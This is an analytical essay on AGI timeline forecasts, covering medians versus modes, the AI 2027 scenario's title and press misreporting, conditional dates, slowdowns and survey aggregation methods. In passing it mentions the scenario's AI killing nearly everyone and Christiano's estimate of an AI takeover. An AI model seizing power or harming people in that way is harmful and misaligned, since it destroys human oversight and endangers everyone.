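The median is best only for someone who wants a small average miss, and even then its average miss is just seven or eight months smaller than the mean's. The argument for it also assumes that a year too early is as bad as a year too late, which few planners would accept. It fails if the forecaster allows for "never", because her average miss is then infinite whichever date she names. To use the argument, she would have to treat "never" as some very late date, such as a thousand years away.

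A better argument is that the median doesn't depend on the scale people use to measure time. On a logarithmic scale, the invented forecast is a symmetrical bell curve whose mode, median and mean all correspond to 10 years. A forecaster who averaged the logarithms of the waiting times would report a mean of 10 years instead of 13.8. One who averaged speeds, the reciprocals of the waiting times, would report 7.3 years. The median is 10 years in every case, because a change of scale doesn't alter which outcomes come before it.

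Using the 50 percent date helps forecasters who first estimate how much computing power AGI will require and then work out the date. If a forecaster thinks a certain amount of training compute has a 50 percent chance of being enough for AGI, and she knows when companies will reach that amount, she has her 50 percent date. Usually she doesn't know when they will reach it, so she has to combine two uncertain quantities, and their medians alone are generally not enough to calculate the median date.

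Suppose AGI requires two steps, one after the other, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), so the 50 percent date for the whole project is 11 years away, rather than the two years that adding the medians would give. Means do add up, at 4.6 years for each step and 9.2 for both. Anyone who builds a forecast out of parts therefore has to combine the full distributions before taking the median.

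Finally, the median is easy to ask for. An interviewer can ask which is more likely, that AGI arrives before 2040 or that it arrives later or never. If the forecaster says "before", the interviewer tries an earlier year, such as 2033, and keeps adjusting the year until the forecaster finds it hard to choose. No question this simple gives the mean. The single most likely year is also easy to ask for, but the answer is unstable. In the invented forecast, the fifth, sixth and seventh years hold 6.7, 6.8 and 6.6 percent of the probability. Moving 0.7 percentage points from the sixth year to the eighth would shift the most likely year by two years without changing the median.

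In practice, surveys tend to ask a harder question. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which respondents saw a 50 percent probability, so each respondent had to search for that year herself. Being easy to ask about may be a good reason to use the median, but it probably isn't why Müller and Bostrom used it.

### Where the convention came from

Forecasters seem to have arrived at 50 percent mainly by reusing one another's questions. The earliest poll that Müller and Bostrom describe didn't mention probability. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years remained before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Someone who answered "20 years" could have meant the most likely date, a date by which they were almost sure it would happen, or anything in between.

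Of Michie's respondents, 1 percent chose 10 years, 17 percent chose 20, 19 percent chose 50 and 25 percent chose more than 50. These figures add up to 62 percent, so some answers are missing, but the median of those listed is 50 years, or 2022.

In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference voted on "the earliest that machines will be able to simulate" every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 41 percent said more than 50 years and 41 percent said never. The word "earliest" made the question ambiguous, because it could mean when such machines would first arrive or the soonest date that anyone should consider possible.

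Two small surveys a few years later reported 50 percent dates. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI about three milestones. The 50 percent dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for producing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median 50 percent date was 2050.

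Müller and Bostrom then used the same three probabilities because, they say, they wanted to compare their results with those of earlier surveys. That explains why they kept the format, but not why anyone first chose 50 percent. The two outer probabilities also received less attention from the start. In the abstract of their paper, they give the 50 and 90 percent dates but omit the 10 percent date of 2022, which was only nine or ten years away when they ran the survey.

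AI Impacts probably took its format from them. Its surveys use the same three probabilities and the same name for the milestone, although they define it differently. They also repeat the instruction to assume no "major negative disruption" to science and the follow-up question about what happens two and thirty years after the milestone. Once these surveys had made the 50 percent date familiar, Metaculus and the modelling groups had a good reason to publish one too, since readers would want to compare forecasts.

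The AI Futures Project used medians in its history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts because it had more past data for medians than for any other statistic. Where it had no median, it estimated one. For example, in 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and the project estimated from this a median of "something like 2070". That estimate depends on the spread of his distribution, which nobody recorded. If his distribution had the same shape as the invented forecast, the median would be in the early 2050s. The project marks its figure as a guess, but on a graph it looks like any other point.

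Company heads mostly give ranges or targets instead of a 50 percent date, and a target needn't be a forecast. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October 2025 that his company had an "internal goal" of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," the Irish Examiner reports in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A listener can't tell from this whether he thought the chance of success was 20 percent or 80 percent.

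### How a mode became a median in the news

The year in the title of *AI 2027* began as a median. When the team started its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2027. In February 2025, when the scenario was nearly finished, he moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, and that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

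The authors did disclose this. In the first footnote, as a comment in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes it, they wrote that their median was somewhat later and that "This scenario depicts something like our mode." The launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had a subtitle that suggested it might be 2028 instead. But neither the footnote nor the subtitle gave each author's median, and the medians differed a good deal. The AI Futures Project later published these figures for AGI:

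| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half. Lifland had never had a median as early as 2027, though his had come seven years closer while the team was writing.

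The mistaken newspaper reports appeared after the group released a new model at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly describes 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely. It then reports "about a three-year delay", with superintelligence now expected in 2034. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in late 2027, so a reader who compares the two dates will see a delay of about seven years. The Irish Examiner article, apparently a reprint of the *Guardian*'s, also calls 2027 a "most likely" guess and then compares it with 2034.

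Both articles quote Kokotajlo's post saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so readers should have known not to count from 2027. The Independent adds that his prediction was by then "around 2030".

The 2034 date came from the model's website, which by default used Lifland's estimates of the model's inputs, such as how fast coding ability improves. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article from the magazine *Inc.*, wrongly attributes the date to Kokotajlo, saying that he "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". It also says that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, but in the scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

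The 2034 date for superintelligence was also not quite Lifland's median, because the website showed what the model produces when every input is at its median value. As in the two-step example above, that date can differ from the median of the results. The group finds the median of the results by running the model many times with inputs drawn at random, and it says the two dates sometimes differ significantly. Lifland's own forecast for TED-AI shows how large the difference can be. He put his median in January 2035, a year and a half earlier than the model's output, because he thought progress after the Automated Coder was too slow in the model. If "output" here means the median of the random runs, the model's 50 percent date for TED-AI was about the middle of 2036. That is about two years after the website's date for superintelligence, even though superintelligence is the harder milestone.

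How far Kokotajlo appears to have changed his mind therefore depends on which dates a reader compares:

| Comparison | Apparent delay |
|---|---|
| Old mode (2027) with his new mode (2028, as Ord reports it) | About 1 year |
| His old median (2028) with his new median (December 2030) | About 2.5 years |
| Old mode (2027) with his new median (December 2030) | About 3.5 years |
| Old mode (2027) with the website's date for superintelligence (2034) | About 7 years |

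Only the first two are directly comparable. They differ because a distribution can stretch toward later dates while its peak hardly moves. This happens when a forecaster becomes less sure that AGI will come soon but still thinks the next few years are the most likely time for it.

The AI Futures Project wrote to the contact address of each publication. One replied and denied that anything was wrong with its article. The group also switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

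Some critics think the group brought this on itself. Most people remember only a document's title, and few read footnotes. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, many will conclude that the authors were wrong, even though the authors thought it more likely than not that AGI would take longer. Kokotajlo has since said that only one of the other titles the team considered, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

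Lifland thinks a scenario can reasonably use the most likely year as long as its authors say so and the year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast. The mode of the invented forecast is within that range, with a 21 percent chance of arrival by then. If the spread were twice as large, the chance of arrival by the mode would be only about 5 percent, and a scenario set in that year would be misleading even if its authors labelled it carefully.

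There is also a reason why detailed scenarios tend to run early. An author who writes down the most likely event at each step leaves out the unlikely ones, and some of those would happen. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange occurs. In any given month the best guess is that nothing does, but over the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 the chance of at least one such event is

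1 − 0.97^33 = 63%

If most surprises cause delays, as a war over the supply of chips would, a story without surprises will usually reach its end too soon. Adding a delay to the story doesn't easily fix this, because any particular delay is improbable.

On balance, the critics seem right about the title but not the scenario. The scenario had to be set in some year, and 2027 was a defensible choice. But when a forecaster puts a single year in a title, readers will take it as her forecast and, following the convention, assume it is her 50 percent date.

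Comparing the scenario's pace with that of real events is a fairer way to judge it, because this doesn't mix two kinds of date. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality is moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At that rate, the scenario's 33 months would take between 37 and 47 months, and the developments of December 2027 would come between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029. This calculation is crude, because progress in the scenario speeds up sharply towards the end and a small lag now could become a large one.

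### What a 50 percent date leaves out

People often take a median to be the date when the forecaster expects the milestone. In the invented forecast, the milestone has only a 10 percent chance of arriving within a year either side of the median, and only a 50 percent chance of arriving within five years either side. If the forecaster said that she "expected" AGI in ten years, she would more likely than not be wrong by several years.

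The forecaster hasn't made a mistake if the date passes and nothing has happened, because she gave that a 50 percent chance, but she does have to revise the date. Suppose she learns nothing over the years except that the milestone hasn't arrived. Her new median is 7.2 years away after five years, still 7.2 after ten, and 7.7 after fifteen. For a decade she could truthfully say "about seven years" every time someone asked, without changing her underlying view.

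This bears on an old complaint about AI forecasts, which Müller and Bostrom note tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever anyone asks. A forecaster with the same shape of distribution and a starting median of 35 years would give that answer from about the 17th year to the 35th. The pattern could therefore come from people who are consistent and very uncertain, or from people who pick a comfortably distant date without much thought, and we can't tell which from the medians alone.

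The most serious omission is the spread. Here are two forecasts with the same lognormal shape and the same median, one with a spread parameter of 0.3 and the other with 1.6:

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent date | 6.8 years away | 1.3 years away |
| 50 percent date | 10 years away | 10 years away |
| 90 percent date | 14.7 years away | 78 years away |
| Chance of arrival within two years | Almost zero | 16% |
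| Chance of no arrival within 50 years | Almost zero | 16% |
| Mode | 9.1 years away | 0.8 years away |
| Mean | 10.5 years away | 36 years away |

Both forecasters can say "my AGI timeline is ten years" and appear to agree. But the first can safely ignore the next two years, while the second thinks there is about a one in six chance that AGI will arrive in that time. If AGI arrived next year, the first forecaster would be astonished and the second only mildly surprised.

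Real groups can differ in the same way. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited authors had the same median answer for the 50 percent date, 2050. But the Greek group's 10 percent date was earlier (2020 against 2024) and its 90 percent date was later (2093 against 2070). The groups had only 26 and 29 respondents, so the differences may be partly chance, but anyone who saw only the 50 percent dates would have thought the groups held the same view.

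## Conditions attached to the date and the chance that it never comes

Even a forecaster who publishes 10, 50 and 90 percent dates may have excluded some possible futures. In the AI Impacts surveys, the dates for HLMI are conditional on science continuing "without major negative disruption", as Grace and colleagues put it. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to suppose that AGI arrives before 2100 and forecast the year.

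Dates like these are conditional because they apply only to futures in which the assumption holds. An unconditional date takes every future into account and is usually later. The gap depends on how likely the assumption is and on what happens if it fails.

### Allowing for "never"

The simplest assumption is that the milestone arrives at some point. Let p be the probability that it does, and let G(t) be the probability that it has arrived by time t, supposing that it arrives at all. The overall probability that it has arrived by time t is then

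F(t) = p × G(t)

The overall 50 percent date is the time at which F(t) is 0.5, which means that

G(t) = 0.5/p

So the forecaster should read her conditional curve at 0.5/p instead of at 0.5.

Suppose the forecaster with the invented distribution decides that it applies only if the milestone arrives, and that there is a 20 percent chance it never will. Her overall 50 percent date is then the point where her curve reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. A standard bell-curve variable falls below 0.32 with that probability, so the date is 10 × e^(0.8 × 0.32), or 12.9 years away. For the 10 percent date she reads the curve at 12.5 percent and gets 4.0 years, up from 3.6. For the 90 percent date she would have to read it at 112.5 percent, so she has no such date. She gives the milestone only an 80 percent chance of ever arriving.

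Other chances of "never" give these results, in years from now:

| Chance of "never" | 10 percent date | 50 percent date | 90 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 10 | 27.9 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 10.5 | 36.5 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 12.9 | None |
| 40% | 4.6 | 21.7 | None |
| 49% | 5.0 | 52 | None |
| 60% | 5.8 | None | None |

As the chance that AGI never comes approaches one half, small changes in that chance move the 50 percent date a lot, and above one half the date doesn't exist. The 10 percent date is barely affected. A sceptic who thinks AGI will probably never come has no 50 percent date, but could still see a one-in-ten chance of it within six years.

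### The panel's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median without saying that it is conditional, so it's easy to come away thinking that experts see an even chance of AGI by then. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a lower figure:

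| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50 percent is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the curve is roughly straight between those years, the overall 50 percent date is 2057 or 2058. A lognormal curve would put it a year or so earlier. The 25 percent date moves less, from 2039 to about 2042.

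The panel's answers don't show when the 90 percent date is, or whether there is one, because the remaining 20 percent covers both AGI after 2100 and no AGI at all. This doesn't affect the 50 percent date, which falls well before 2100.

Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a conditional median of 2047. If their curve rises as quickly after the median as the experts' does, their overall 50 percent date is 2054 or 2055.

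All of these conversions are approximate, because the 80 percent and the 2050 are medians of answers to separate questions. The expert with the middle probability needn't be the expert with the middle date. Take three imaginary panellists, each of whose conditional curves rises by 25 percentage points in the 15 years after its median, as the panel's does:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Conditional 50% date | Overall 50% date |
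|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Second | 80% | 2035 | 2042 or 2043 |
| Third | 60% | 2065 | 2085 |

The median probability is 80 percent and the median conditional date is 2050, as in the real survey, so the conversion gives 2057 or 2058. But the median of the panellists' own overall dates is 2050. If the first and third panellists swapped their conditional dates, the two published medians would stay the same, but the median overall date would be 2065. The institute could remove this uncertainty by converting each panellist's answers first and then taking the median. Until it does, 2057 is a better estimate for the panel than 2050, but it could be wrong by several years in either direction.

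Another way to avoid the problem is to ask for overall probabilities from the start, as the institute's 2022 tournament did in its question about Nick Bostrom. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers for 2050 as 20.5 percent among superforecasters and 45.5 percent among all experts. The comparable figures for the 2026 panel are a little over 40 percent for superforecasters and 40 percent for experts. By these figures, superforecasters have become much more confident of AGI by 2050, while experts haven't, even after four years of rapid progress. The 2026 definition is stricter and the experts aren't the same people, so the experts' figure may hide a real change of mind. But a reader who took the panel's 50 percent for 2050 at face value would think the experts' confidence had risen.

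### Assumptions that can fail without ruling out the milestone

The rule for "never" is simple because nothing happens in the futures that the condition excludes. Most assumptions are different. A war that disrupted science might delay HLMI by ten years without preventing it. If q is the probability that the assumption holds, G(t) is the curve if it does and H(t) is the curve if it doesn't, the overall curve is

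F(t) = q × G(t) + (1 − q) × H(t)

AI Impacts asked respondents only for G(t), which reached 50 percent in 2047 in the 2023 survey. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of major disruption before then. If disruption always pushes HLMI beyond 2047, the overall chance of HLMI by that year is 40 percent. If disruption only halves the chance, the overall figure is 45 percent. Calculating an overall date for HLMI from the survey therefore requires guessing both how likely disruption is and how much it would lower the chance of HLMI.

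The direction of the effect is at least clear for the AI Futures Project's assumption, because the date when a system will be built can't be earlier than the date when it could be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives dates for the Automated Coder from three of the group's forecasters, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The last column below shows roughly how each median would change if the forecaster saw a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that delayed the milestone until at least 2040. It uses a lognormal curve between each forecaster's 50 and 90 percent dates.

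| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | 50% date with a possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Summer 2028 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Early 2033 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Early 2037 |

Allowing for a 30 percent chance of a slowdown makes Kokotajlo's median nine months later and Lifland's about seven years later. The new median falls where the original curve reaches 71 percent (0.5/0.7). Kokotajlo's curve is still steep just after its original median, so it reaches 71 percent soon, while Lifland's is much flatter. The published medians, which assume no slowdown, therefore understate how much the two forecasts differ.

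It also makes the group's forecasts harder to compare over time. Kokotajlo's August median is about seven months earlier than the mid-2028 date that the AI Futures Project gave in April, before it stated the assumption. New evidence and better methods probably explain most of the difference, but some could come from clarifying what the forecast was about.

### When companies choose to slow down

A few years ago, few readers would have cared whether a forecast was about what was feasible or what would happen, because the leading companies were moving about as fast as they could. That changed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run of that kind. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and the company also shelved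 the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The same month, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman said he agreed.

A two-week pause can't delay a milestone by much more than two weeks. It matters more as evidence that companies will sometimes stop when they are frightened, which makes a longer pause easier to imagine. Shelving a release delays only milestones that require a commercial product, such as AGI as the panel defines it.

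Taken literally, the AI Futures Project's assumption failed two days after the August forecast came out, when OpenAI announced its two-week pause. The group's next update, in November 2026, has a looser condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their main reason for forecasting earlier dates was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate.

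"Substantial" would fail the clairvoyance test because it sets no threshold. Two weeks presumably doesn't count and two years presumably does, but someone will have to decide whether four months does.

The update also argues that companies should pause or slow down. If they do, and TED-AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast won't have been wrong, because its condition won't have been met. That is fair, since forecasters shouldn't lose credit for a warning that people acted on. But critics can't score the forecast until they agree on whether a substantial slowdown took place.

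The group's forecasts assume that nobody slows down, so a reader who wants to estimate what will actually happen has to include her own estimate of the chance of a slowdown. If she sees a 30 percent chance of one that would delay TED-AI beyond 2027, the group's range of 35 to 65 percent for TED-AI before 2028 falls to about 25 to 46 percent, which puts even the most confident member's forecast below 50 percent.

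The two kinds of date could be far apart. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the slowdown that the AI Futures Project recommends, under which development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The group's scenario for this, *AI 2040: Plan A*, runs year by year to 2040 but is not a second, much later timeline, though a reader could easily mistake it for one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list", in which America makes only good choices. The scenario gives no probability that any of this will happen, so it can't supply the missing half of the forecast.

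The group has defended its choice by arguing that a date for what is feasible is more informative than an attempt to allow for every possible level of slowdown. That seems right for a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. Such a date is less helpful to someone choosing a career, whose prospects depend on what actually happens, including any slowdown.

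### Slowdowns are more likely when AI is moving fast

Multiplying a forecast's probability by the chance that nobody slows AI down works only if a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI turns out to advance. But governments and companies are probably more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly enough to alarm them.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a related flaw in conditional forecasts generally. People who ask what the economy will do if the Democrats win an election usually want to know what effect the victory would have. A conditional forecast does not isolate that effect, because a Democratic victory may also be a sign of something else that affects the economy.

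Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AGI will be feasible by 2028 or only in 2040. She expects a long pause in 60 percent of the fast futures and 10 percent of the slow ones. Out of 100 futures, 50 are fast, and 20 of those have no pause. The other 50 are slow, and 45 of those have no pause. She could then give three different answers for the chance of AGI by 2028:

- 50 percent, if she imagines that nobody is able to pause;
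- 31 percent (20 out of 65), if she considers only the futures in which nobody does pause;
- 20 percent, if she is asked what will happen.

The second answer is the correct one to use in the conversion formula. The chance of no pause is 65 percent, and 0.65 × 0.31 gives the correct 20 percent. But the phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" seems to describe the first answer, and 0.65 × 0.5 gives 33 percent, which is much too high. The slowdown dates calculated above for Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland have the same weakness, and the true dates would be later still if slowdowns are more likely in fast futures.

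### Forecasters who give both

Few forecasters publish one date for what is feasible and another for what they expect, though some come close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if "we do nothing to slow down" and nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028. He adds that a pause would lengthen these timelines, but he doesn't say how likely a pause is or how much time it would add. He doesn't attach the no-slowdown condition to the 2027 forecast, so it's unclear whether that figure already allows for a slowdown.

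Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, separates the two cases more clearly, but for a risk instead of a date. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. With realistic policy responses, he expects the chance to be lower but still "exceptionally high", though he doesn't put a number on it.

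Scott Alexander divides the forecast differently. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He separately forecasts the wait from that point until AI is actually doing half of those jobs, with a 25 percent chance that it is under 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it is under 10. He declines to give a 75 percent figure for the wait because by then other changes would have made the question meaningless.

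Adding his two medians gives 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge work, though the true median is probably later, since both waits could be very long. He considers regulation only in the second forecast. His reasons for a late AGI are technical, such as a shortage of computing power or an AI that can't learn on the job, and don't include a deliberate pause in development. So a reader who worries about pauses would still have to adjust the 2034 date.

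## How surveys produce a 50 percent year

Alexander could state his own 50 percent date, but a survey's 50 percent date is calculated and may not match any participant's own. AI Impacts calculated its 2047 date for HLMI from 1,714 people's answers. The organisers had to decide how to word the question, how to turn each person's answers into a curve, and how to combine the curves.

### One respondent's answers

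The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, repeated almost unchanged in 2023, has two forms of the HLMI question. In the "fixed-probabilities" form, respondents give the number of years until they expect a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of HLMI existing. In the "fixed-years" form, they give the probability that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. Half of the respondents got each form. Either way, each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on their cumulative probability curve.

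Suppose she writes 5, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probabilities form. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to her three points. It has much the same lopsided shape as the lognormal distribution in the invented forecast, and two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time. A computer adjusts both numbers to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and her three probabilities. The fit here is good, with about 10 percent at 5 years, 50 percent at 20 and 88 percent at 50.

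From then on, the calculation uses her curve instead of her answers. On that curve, the chance of HLMI by 2047 is about 58 percent, although she never gave a figure for that year. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities for 2047 from all the respondents' curves, then do the same for every other year. These averages form the aggregate curve, which crosses 50 percent in 2047.

The average can be 50 percent even if no respondent gave that answer, for example if half said 10 percent and half said 90. The published chart can make the respondents look more united than they were, because it has a narrow band around the aggregate curve. The band is a confidence interval for the average, so it shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. It's narrow because the sample was large. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would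 cover almost the whole chart.

A fitted curve is least reliable beyond the dates respondents were asked about. The fixed-years form of the FAOL question stops at 50 years, but the published 50 percent date is 93 years away. The median answers were 0 percent for 10 years, 2 percent for 20 and 10 percent for 50. If someone gave exactly those answers, one gamma curve would come within half a percentage point of all three and reach 50 percent after about 158 years. Another would come within about two points and reach 50 percent after 329 years. The fitting rule selects the closer curve, but a respondent who wrote "0%" was probably rounding, so her answers give little reason to choose it over the other.

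### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The two forms of the question produce very different dates. In 2023, the 50 percent date for HLMI was 2040 among people who were asked for years (the fixed-probabilities form) and 2057 among people who were asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year move in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It's more than three times the five-year move, to 2042, that Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports for the 2024 survey. That 13-year move still seems real, because AI Impacts combined both forms each time. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

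The same thing happened with the other timing questions, and in every survey from 2016 to 2023. Adamczewski looked at the answers about full automation of retail salespeople's work. People asked for probabilities gave a median of 50 percent by 2043, but only about 15 percent of those asked for years gave a 50 percent date of 2043 or later.

One possible cause is that people sometimes say "50 percent" to mean "I don't know", as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found. Someone who thinks HLMI is very likely within 40 years but feels unable to put a number on it might write 50 percent, which would make her curve later than her real view. The fixed-probabilities form avoids this because the 50 percent is already in the question.

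The published medians allow a rough check of this idea, which neither Grace and colleagues' discussion of the effect nor Adamczewski's reanalysis tests. The middle column below comes from a gamma curve fitted to the median answers (5, 20 and 50 years) of people asked for years. The last column shows the median answers of people asked for probabilities.

| Time from the survey | Chance of HLMI, from people asked for years | Chance of HLMI, from people asked for probabilities |
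|---|---|---|
| 10 years | About 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | About 81% | 50% |

If many people wrote 50 percent because they didn't know, the medians in the last column should be closer to 50 than those in the middle column. They are closer at 40 years but further away at 10 and 20 years. So the habit might explain part of the difference at 40 years, but it can't explain the differences at 10 and 20.

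In the FAOL answers for the nearer dates, few respondents can have written 50 percent to mean "no idea" either. The 85th percentile answer was 10 percent for 10 years and 30 percent for 20, so no more than about 15 percent of respondents can have written 50 percent for either date. AI Impacts could test the idea properly by asking everyone who writes 50 percent whether they mean an even chance or have no idea.

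Another possibility is that some people misread the fixed-years form. It asks for the chance that HLMI exists by each date, so the probability should never fall as the dates get later. But 196 of the 2,778 participants gave at least one set of answers in which it fell, and Grace and colleagues removed those sets. Seven of the 196 also gave answers that added up to 100 percent, as if they were dividing the probability among separate periods.

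Some people who made this mistake would have passed the check because their numbers happened to rise. If a respondent wrote 10, 30 and 50 percent for three separate periods, she would mean a 10 percent chance of HLMI within 10 years, 40 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 40. AI Impacts would put her 50 percent date about 40 years away, when she thought it was between 20 and 40. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

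The fixed-probabilities form may also make it harder to express doubt. Respondents are asked how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 90 percent chance of existing, which suggests that the chance will eventually reach 90 percent. People who disagreed could type "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100,000,000 years. Apparently nobody did so for the 50 percent date. The mean answer was 1,310 years, and a single "never" among the roughly 850 people asked would have raised it by more than 100,000 years. For the 90 percent date, the mean suggests that about four people typed "never".

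Müller and Bostrom included a box marked "never", and about one in six respondents ticked it for the 90 percent date. Their milestone was easier than the AI Impacts one, so we would expect fewer people to rule it out, not more. The surveys had different respondents and took place about a decade apart, but the box probably explains some of the difference, since a doubter filling in the fixed-years form can write low probabilities instead.

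More than one of these explanations may be true, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that, to reduce confusion, each participant gets the same form of question throughout, so nobody can check whether individuals contradict themselves. Asking a small group both forms, some weeks apart, would show whether people change their answers and which answer they prefer when they see the two together.

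The survey's shorter-term tasks might eventually show which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts asked about all 39 of them in both forms, and some of the forecast dates have already passed. But the form that is more accurate for a task like folding laundry may not be more accurate for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues accept that sensitivity to wording is evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages. They mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but a factor of two in the HLMI date is still large. The *FAQ* recommends treating the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

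### Ways to combine forecasts

Suppose a survey has only three respondents, an optimist, a moderate and a sceptic. Each thinks that AGI has the same chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. The optimist's chance is about 13 percent a year, the moderate's 3.4 percent and the sceptic's 0.14 percent. Their 50 percent dates are 5, 20 and 500 years away. If a person's 50 percent date is m years away, the probability that AGI has arrived after t years is

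1 − 0.5^(t/m)

Averaging the three forecast dates gives 175 years, mostly because the sceptic's date is so late. The median is 20 years, which is the moderate's date.

AI Impacts averages probabilities instead of dates. The optimist gives AGI a 95 percent chance of arriving within about 21 years, the moderate 52 percent and the sceptic 3 percent. These average to 50 percent, so the combined 50 percent date is about 21 years away, even though the three people disagree sharply about whether AGI will have arrived by then.

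A fourth method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. It converts each probability into odds, which are the chance that the event has happened divided by the chance that it hasn't. It then multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root. Adamczewski gives an example with two forecasters, in which one says 10 percent and the other lowers her estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The ordinary average falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, while the geometric method's result falls from 3.2 to 1.0 percent.

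Here are the results of all four methods for the three respondents, in years from now:

| Method | 10% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the dates | 27 | 175 | 406 |
| Median of the dates | 3.0 | 20 | 46 |
| Average of the probabilities | 1.9 | 21 | 368 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.1 | 23 | 42 |

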